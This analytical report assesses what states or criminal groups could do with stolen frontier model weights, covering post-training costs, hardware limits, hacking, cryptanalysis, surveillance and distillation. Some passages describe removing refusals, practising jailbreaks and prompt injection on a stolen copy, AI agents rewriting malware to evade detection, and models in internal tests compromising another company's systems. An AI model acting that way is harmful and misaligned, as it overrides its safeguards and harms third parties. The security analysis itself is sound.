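In practice, errors can often be repaired, and agent training seems to help considerably with this. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a four-billion-parameter model before and after such training. On programming tasks, the trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations, slightly worse than a coin toss. But when the researchers inserted a mistake and let each version continue, the trained one finished 38.5% of the tasks and the untrained one 22.9%. Unlike in the mathematics experiments, the trained version's lead persisted as the number of attempts grew, though it shrank when the models had only a few turns to act.

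Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report a smaller effect in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They used questions that need two searches, the second depending on what the first finds. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 out of 100 and the untrained one 77. Training did not improve the model's mathematics without tools. The untrained model had already learned to follow instructions, and the one Zhu and colleagues used probably had too. A true base model would presumably have done worse.

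A high pass@k is also less useful to an attacker than to a researcher, who has an answer key. The attacker has to work out which of 256 answers is right. This can be easy for software, which the attacker can test by running it, but for a laboratory procedure each check may take a trained biologist weeks. The 256 attempts also take 256 times as much computing as one, and a failed intrusion into a guarded network may alert its defenders. To get much out of a base model's hidden abilities, a thief would have to make them reliable through post-training.

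### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a base model, the reasoning models built from it, and the cost of both. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining, including extending how much text the model can take in, used 2.78 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.57 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

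*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model, without first showing it any human-written reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared them with the known solution or ran the code against tests. The training took 198 hours on 512 chips and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote much longer answers in which it checked its own work and tried alternatives.

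R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it again, beginning with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| | V3-Base, before training | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
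| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | not reported | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers its answers) | not reported | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | not reported | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Added training cost | none | $202,000 | $92,000 more |

The two models together cost $294,000, about 5% of what the base model had cost. On these figures, someone who stole V3-Base would have saved 95% of the total cost, and post-training was a cheap finishing step.

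The figures make the thief's work look somewhat easier than it would be. They leave out experiments on a smaller model, and R1 also needed data that DeepSeek already had or had to prepare, including 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by quality. V3-Base was also not entirely raw, because the web pages it was trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concedes that the model may have learned from them indirectly.

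The gains were also uneven, and were greatest where a program could check the answer quickly. Testing a software repair takes much longer, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on repair tasks, where R1 scored 49.2% against 42.0% for V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base model. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator at all, so an attacker who wanted an agent would still have had to do most of the work.

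### Post-training has become a larger share of the work

R1 dates from January 2025, and post-training budgets have grown since. Post-training the first assistant version of DeepSeek's V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The company had built over 1,800 practice environments for agents, with 85,000 tasks, and it attributed open-weight models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little spending on post-training.

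Cursor, an American company that makes a programming editor, has gone much further. It built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor executive quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the Kimi model. For the next version, Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share at 85%, which is nearly six times the computing that went into the model it started from (85 / 15). Cursor's share includes some further pretraining, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026), so the figure for post-training alone must be lower.

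The leading laboratories don't disclose how they divide their spending, but if they divide it in a similar way, a thief who takes only the base model misses a large part of what makes the product good. However, an outside team can add much of that itself. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on someone else's weights, as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering. A government laboratory with comparable engineers and chips could hope to do something similar with a stolen model.

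According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now also adds records of agents at work during midtraining, as the K2 Team did, so a base model stolen today probably needs less work to become an agent than V3-Base did. It still needs far more than the $294,000 spent on R1 would suggest. On balance, bigger post-training budgets make a stolen base model less valuable, especially to thieves who cannot do the post-training themselves.

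### What the weights leave out

A weights file is the product of training, but it does not include the training code, the data, the practice environments or the programs that check answers. A developer may also use reward models, which score answers that no simple program can check, and these have their own weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, agrees with RAND that stolen weights can reveal a model's architecture, "but not much else". However, if the model was trained on internal documents, a thief might learn some of the developer's research secrets by asking the model about them.

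Most of the know-how can't be read from the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, passes each token through only some of its parts, and the software that generates answers can choose different parts than the training software does. DeepSeek found that forcing both to use the same parts was crucial for stable reinforcement learning. Nobody could work that out from the finished weights, and a laboratory that doesn't know it may waste months on failed runs.

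Agents also depend on software that lets the model edit files, run commands and search. A thief has to rebuild this software, and the model may work less well with tools it wasn't trained on. Even running the model can take new engineering. DeepSeek-V4's design breaks assumptions in standard software for serving models, so DeepSeek wrote its own memory management system. Someone who stole a model with an unpublished design might have to do similar work without the designers' help.

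Stolen weights therefore give a thief one model but not the ability to make its successor. Banerjee adds that a thief who can take the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too, which is a reason to protect both.

### Which copy is worth most?

Nobody seems to have compared the three kinds of copy in an experiment, so any ranking has to be based on the costs and results above.

A state with its own AI laboratories could make good use of a base model because it has the engineers and chips for post-training. It could train the model in its own language, with its own tools, for military or intelligence work. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model can also still produce some solutions that the finished one no longer can. But the state would have to repeat the developer's post-training, probably with weaker methods, since a laboratory with better methods would have less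 reason to steal the model.

The finished model comes with that work already done. A state can remove its refusals with almost no effort and can still train it further. The state can also use it to train smaller models by distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, extended what a smaller model could solve. For most purposes, then, a state should prefer the finished model to the base model. A reduced-refusal model is only slightly better than the finished one, because the state could easily remove the refusals itself.

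Timing can reverse this order. A new model exists first as a base model, and during that period it may be the most capable set of weights the developer has. A state that expects only one chance to steal might reasonably choose it over last year's finished model. The base model would also become more valuable if developers found a kind of refusal training that fine-tuning could not undo.

A base model is least useful to a criminal or terrorist group without a laboratory. The group could probably turn it into a simple chat assistant, since DeepSeek's first post-training of V3 cost only about $10,000, although that relied on answers from an existing reasoning model. Training a capable agent would be harder because it requires practice environments, reliable checks and people who have done it before. Such a group might do better with an open-weight model that someone else has already finished.

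A finished model would suit the group much better, but the group would still have to remove the refusals without damaging the model, as Murphy and colleagues did with one version of R1. A less experienced group might not notice any damage. It would gain most from a reduced-refusal model, which follows instructions, has the full benefit of post-training and needs no further training, only enough hardware to run it.

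## What could a state do with an unreleased model?

A stolen model is only useful to someone with the chips to run it, and a shortage of chips limits some uses far more than others. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory while the model runs. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes. For a trillion-parameter model with a 2-terabyte file, the thief needs

2,000 / 141 ≈ 14.2,

which means 15 chips just to hold the weights. Servers usually contain eight, so in practice the thief would use two servers with 16 chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, they would cost $640,000. If the thief rounded the weights to 8 bits, a single server would be enough.

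One copy can work on many tasks at once, but each task takes up more memory, for the text the model has read and written so far. Sixteen chips have 2,256 gigabytes between them, which leaves 256 after loading the weights. If a long task needs 5 gigabytes, the copy can handle about 50 at a time. At 40 tokens a second on each task, it would produce 2,000 tokens a second, or about 173 million a day. (The last two inputs are assumptions, and cautious ones. A well-tuned service would get several times as much out of the same chips.)

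A million simultaneous tasks would need far more hardware:

1,000,000 / 50 × 16 = 320,000 chips.

Engineers can reduce this by spreading one set of weights over more chips, which leaves more room for tasks. But the tasks alone would still fill 5,000,000 / 141 ≈ 35,500 chips. Few governments have a data centre of that size to spare, so a workforce of millions would be hard to run even though one copy is easy.

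### Finding software flaws and running intrusions

Most software contains mistakes that let outsiders do things its makers never intended. A capable model can read the code, guess where such a mistake might be and test the guess. An attacker usually has to combine several of these flaws with stolen passwords and careless settings to reach an organisation's data. Governments already employ specialists to do this, and a model could do much of the same work faster and on more targets.

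Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5, in April 2026. Over a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's own developers. They affected every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic found that the model could also exploit such flaws when a user told it to. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting flaws in real software, it scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

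The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

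The institute also ran a longer test on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker willing to use more tokens would probably have done better. The AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the range in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The first version had never finished Cooling Tower.

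These early ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders, models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, and the AI Security Institute had planted a way in. The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy follows many recommended defensive practices and has no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off beat the range in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

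Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

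At these prices, the cost of computing is no obstacle to an intrusion. If a stolen model matched GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours per intrusion, one copy handling 50 tasks at once could complete about 78 such intrusions a day (50 × 24 / 15.4).

Real networks would be harder to hack than the simulated one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulation and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some tasks require finding a previously unknown flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that that model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the top level. The best-protected systems, which a state might most want to enter, could still resist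 a model of this strength. But a state would have its own hackers to help where the model got stuck.

Weaker models are already useful in real espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used Claude at every stage of its operations. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Human operators intervened mainly to adjust the workflow. None of the hacking cases in the report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

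Many attackers don't need a stolen model. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said the attackers had used no new weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency partly blamed cheap open models. A state can break into a poorly secured company without stealing anything from an AI laboratory. The advantage of a stronger model is that it can reach targets that have already fixed the familiar weaknesses.

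### Speeding up AI research

A rival's laboratory could use the stolen model to help develop its own next model. The stolen model could write training code, diagnose failed training runs or build practice environments for agents, which do not come with the weights. It could also produce training data for smaller models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that this use makes internal models especially attractive to China, since some of them exist specifically to automate AI research.

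It is harder to say how much time a copy would save. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* judged that two updated models did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so that judgement is a poor guide to what a thief might take today.

Even a very good research model can't speed up everything. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six for reading, programming and analysis and four for experiments that occupy the chips. A model that cuts the first part from six weeks to one shortens the project to five weeks, so research goes twice as fast. If the first part took no time at all, the project would still take four weeks, and the gain would be

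10 / 4 = 2.5 times.

A model could raise that ceiling by choosing better experiments, so that fewer are needed. But the remaining experiments still need chips, and chips running the stolen model can't be used for them. Hardware therefore limits this use more than any other. A few copies of the model would help a small team, but replacing thousands of researchers and running their experiments takes a large data centre.

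The Cipher Brief suggests that distillation would let Chinese developers get around American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This is partly right, because the smaller model that distillation produces needs fewer chips to run. But distillation would not reduce the number of chips needed to train a new frontier model.

### Attacking cryptography

A state with a secret method of breaking a widely used cipher could read other governments' messages, including encrypted traffic it recorded years ago. Such a method would be worth more than almost any single intrusion. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presents two results that bear on whether a model could find such a method.

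One concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove that a message or website comes from the person or organisation it claims to. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology competition to find signatures that quantum computers could not break, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The work was supervised by one Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this kind of cryptography.

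HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Several copies of Mythos Preview, working together, found one. One copy had rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

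The attack roughly halves the effective length of the key, which is a much bigger change than it may sound. The expected work of breaking the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a reduction by a factor of

2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million.

The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no deployed system relied on HAWK.

The other result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need to get 2^105 messages of their choosing encrypted, so nobody could carry out the attack. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), calls the two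 results very different in quality.

The AES work also shows how much human help the model needed. At first, it declined to look for a new attack on the grounds that such a well-studied cipher had none to find. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to aim for something worth publishing. It then found the main idea after three days and three substantive prompts. By the time it had refined the attack, it had written about a billion tokens. One copy on 16 chips, producing 173 million tokens a day, could write that many in about six days, so the hardware limit hardly matters for this kind of work. Checking took longer than discovery, with two researchers needing nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. A state with experienced codebreakers would have an advantage in checking such results.

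Neither result lets anyone read real traffic. Anthropic expects that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and may have weaknesses that models will soon find. As a small example, Mythos Preview developed a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

A spy agency may be able to defeat encryption without a mathematical breakthrough. Mythos Preview had already found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other software uses for encryption. Such errors can let an attacker bypass a cipher that is itself sound. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack on it in June, before publishing the attack. A state that found a comparable flaw in a system people use would have strong reason to keep it secret.

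### Chemical and biological weapons

A model could search the literature for a weapons programme, help to plan its work and suggest why something had failed. Anthropic's June warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards, described earlier, was about this kind of help.

OpenAI also treats the risk as real. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, it plans to reserve its models' highest-risk abilities in biology and chemistry for vetted organisations, which would receive versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol does better than GPT-5.5 on GeneBench, a test of long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology, while using fewer tokens. GeneBench measures ordinary science, so the result is little evidence of whether someone could build a weapon.

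The evidence on biological weapons is weaker than the evidence on hacking. A test can show whether a model broke into a network, but nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so the evidence is largely developers' and experts' judgement of the models' answers. A model also can't supply materials, equipment or practical skill. A state with an established programme already has these, along with specialists, so the model would mostly save it time. A state starting from little would learn more from the model, but would also have to acquire more that the model can't supply.

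The secrecy of a private copy may matter to a state as much as the knowledge the model provides. Scientists in a covert programme could hardly send their questions to an American company that records them. They could use a private copy freely, and one copy would be enough for the whole programme.

The copy would also stay useful for a long time. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo was asked whether a stolen model loses its value once a better one appears. Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of securing weights, thought this mattered for economic competition between countries, but not for the abuse that worried him most. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to the next version.

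### Surveillance and intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can read. A model can translate messages intercepted from foreign targets or a government's own citizens, pick out the people who appear in several collections and summarise what they seem to be planning.

The Russian group that used Claude for its intrusions also used it, according to Anthropic, to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In one case, the group had stolen the development software for a drone's vision system. It spent several days working backwards from the software to the product's design, parts list and suppliers, and to details of an unannounced product from the same manufacturer. Anthropic's report also describes surveillance systems that other users built to identify and monitor dissidents.

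Work on selected targets needs little hardware, but watching a whole population needs a good deal. Suppose a government wanted the model to write a 1,000-token assessment of each of 100 million people every day. That is 100 billion tokens, and at 173 million per copy it would take

100,000 million / 173 million ≈ 580 copies,

or roughly 9,300 chips. A major power could manage this, especially since a well-tuned service would need fewer, but a smaller state might struggle. Either could also do it more cheaply by letting a small open-weight model read everything and pass on the most interesting 1%. The stolen model would then need only six copies on 96 chips.

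Hardware therefore limits mass surveillance only if the state uses its best model on everyone. Theft is also less important here, because simple screening does not require a frontier model. A stolen frontier model would be more useful for examining people and documents that had already attracted attention.

### Attacking the developer's public models

A state could also use a stolen copy to practice attacks on models in public use. Whoever stole the weights of Mythos 5.2 would also have those of Fable 5.2, on which many businesses now rely. The thief could look for prompts that get past Fable's refusals. A spy agency might be more interested in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for somebody else's AI agent to carry out. If a ministry lets an agent handle its correspondence, prompt injection could be an easier way to get its files than breaking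 into its network.

An attacker with the weights can try to get past the model's refusals any number of times without leaving a record with the developer, and can also follow the calculations between the question and the answer. A customer whose attempt fails usually sees only a refusal, but someone with the weights can measure whether a change of wording brought the model closer to complying. Sixteen chips would be more than enough to run these attempts and measurements.

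The case for this use is based on how the products work, not on a measured attack, and there are reasons to expect it to be less useful than the others. An attack that works on the copy may fail on the live product, which can also have classifiers that the thief lacks. If the model is unreleased, the thief would have to wait for its launch, and further training in the meantime could remove some of the weaknesses. A base model would be the least useful for practice, since most of the behaviour the attacker wants to exploit comes from post-training. Still, a thief with an early copy might have months to prepare, while the developer would have no particular reason to look for those weaknesses.

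### What "unreleased" adds

Most of these uses would also be possible with a stolen copy of a public model. An unreleased model is more dangerous largely because of timing. When Anthropic first described the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 99% of them were still unfixed. Anthropic held back the model's general release so that defenders could start fixing them first. A state with a copy would have had the same head start, and a state that stole the model during training could have begun before the defenders did.

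Defenders catch up once they know what is coming. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its kernel, the core of the operating system, in a single month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Each fix makes a stolen model a little less useful for hacking, at least against organisations that install the fix. This gives thieves a reason to act early and developers a reason to share new models with defenders soon after training them.

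Defenders also know less about a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, and was surprised by the result. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin reproduces. Anyone who had judged the danger by GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range, would have badly underestimated its successors. A research model that the company never means to release might get no outside test. The Cipher Brief warns that foreign hackers could know more about American internal models than American security officials do.

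A developer cannot see how a stolen copy of its model is misused, whether or not the model is public. Anthropic could reconstruct the Russian group's methods, disrupt the operation and alert the authorities because the group was using its service. Investigators can still learn to recognise a stolen model's output by studying the public version, but they may have no version to study if the model is unreleased.

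Being first to use an untested model is also risky for the thief, because the model may do things nobody asked it to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running without production safeguards or system prompts, and one of them was an unreleased research model. A state that ran a stolen research model would take a similar risk with its own networks, and it would know less about the model than the people who trained it.

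## How much would theft add to what rival states already have?

A state can get a strong model without stealing one. It can download the best open-weight model for free, and several Chinese companies build and publish such models, which trail the best closed models by only months. Rivals can also learn from the closed models by distillation, which requires only access to the public product. A stolen model also falls behind, because it stays the same while other models improve. If all this is right, a state that steals weights runs a difficult and diplomatically risky operation to get something it could have had by waiting. Banerjee makes a version of this argument and doubts that frontier weights would add much if open models are just a couple of months behind.

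The argument works well for a chatbot that the public can already use, but much less well for an unreleased model.

### How far behind are open models?

In 2026, several groups measured how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, all using roughly the same method. They took an open model's score and looked for the date when the best closed models had been at that level. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used indexes that combine many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and later, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Two estimates cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models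 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

| Source | Open model | Subject | Lag behind released closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January to May | General | 4 months on average; 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
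| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of how catching up is defined. Epoch AI used a generous standard, counting an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated samples of the test data. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

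The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. A thief therefore gains the least by stealing weights just before a strong open release.

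Popular tests probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Easy tests also hide differences. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. On building exploits for known flaws in a browser's code, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%.

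News coverage tends to focus on tests in which rival models do well. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its success in tests of front-end coding, the visible part of websites. A week after the model's launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a larger gap in cyber capabilities. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated intrusion described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, which the strongest models managed in about 20. However, it completed the whole simulated intrusion once in ten attempts, which no model had done before that spring.

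### The lag behind unreleased models

The table compares open models only with models that developers had already announced or released. Someone who steals an unreleased model also gains the time between its first use inside the laboratory and its release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

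Outsiders cannot measure how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, but release dates offer a clue. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the general public, two months later in June. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, so the full gap was longer. If the usual gap is about three months, an open model four months behind the best released model is about seven months behind the best unreleased one.

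The open-weight lag can overstate how far behind a rival state is, because its laboratories may have models whose weights they haven't published. Alibaba, for instance, sells access to some of its models without publishing the weights. When a laboratory does publish them, the delay after launch can be short. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For China, the relevant comparison is therefore between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whether or not either has been released. For states without a strong AI industry, it is between a stolen model and the models they can download.

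### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model, which Anthropic does not sell in China. They bought access through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

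DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude included requests to explain the reasoning behind an answer and to grade other answers, which would let Claude serve as a judge in reinforcement learning. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million concentrated on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

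OpenAI and Google also reported distillation. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect its models' answers and had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract its model's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

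The White House also made this accusation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, which said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum is quoted in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA issued their own warning. When TechInformed reported on Anthropic's allegations, none of the three Chinese companies had publicly answered them.

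The campaigns probably took place. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It is far less certain how much the campaigns helped. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' progress depends in significant part on what they took from American models, but it competes with those companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

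CNAS infers that distillation helps Chinese AI companies because capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble for nothing. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University who said that these companies must stop relying on shortcuts. But CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the gain. A proper experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, perhaps because those abilities are easiest to distill, or perhaps because the companies put most of their own effort there.

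The amount of text gives some idea of what was possible. CNAS reports an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and says that even a third of the total would be larger by orders of magnitude. An equal third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the campaigns were far from equal. If all exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's share was

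150,000 / 16,000,000 × 150 to 400 billion ≈ 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens,

less than R1's own examples. Anthropic's figures therefore make a much better case against MiniMax and Moonshot than against DeepSeek, the company that alarmed Washington in the first place.

### What distillation can't copy

The measured lag of open models already reflects any help they got from distillation, so claiming that distillation closes the rest of the gap counts that help twice. If Moonshot trained its Kimi models partly on Claude's answers, the lag of two or three months is what remained after that help.

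A distiller also can't query an unreleased model, which has no public interface, so distillation is a poor substitute for stealing one.

A company that distills a released model gets only the answers the developer lets through. Many American companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is why DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to make Claude reconstruct it. Classifiers also block many requests about hacking and biology. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results at building exploits. This is plausible because a company can't easily collect examples that the original model's classifiers block, but Moonshot may instead have worked harder on other abilities.

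These limits don't apply to a thief who has the weights. The thief can read the hidden reasoning and see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, while a customer sees only the token it outputs. Those probabilities carry more information for training a student model than the text does.

In one respect, though, distilling through a public interface is better than owning the weights, because the answers come from the developer's chips. At the 173 million tokens a day assumed earlier for one copy on 16 chips, producing Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would take

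150,000 / 173 ≈ 870 days to 400,000 / 173 ≈ 2,300 days.

A hundred copies could do it in 9 to 23 days, but they would need 1,600 chips. CNAS points out that distillation frees the Chinese companies' scarce computing power for other work. If American developers manage to shut down the distillation campaigns, the lag and the reward for stealing weights will probably grow.

### How fast does a stolen model lose its value?

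Once an open model matches a stolen one's abilities, anyone can download the open model, remove its refusals and run it just as privately. The stolen model can still help someone do something terrible, as Nevo pointed out about old models, but the state would then be equally dangerous without the theft.

A theft matters because of what the state can do with the model before others catch up, and the effects can last much longer than its lead. The state may still have access to networks it broke into, may have read secrets that stay useful for years, or may have trained a better model of its own.

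A simple formula captures most of this. Let L be the months of lead that the theft removes, d the months it takes to put the copy to use, and v what the extra ability is worth per month. Then

value = v × (L − d),

or nothing if d is larger than L. The quantity v measures the improvement over what the state already has, so a superb model can have a low v if the state's own is nearly as good.

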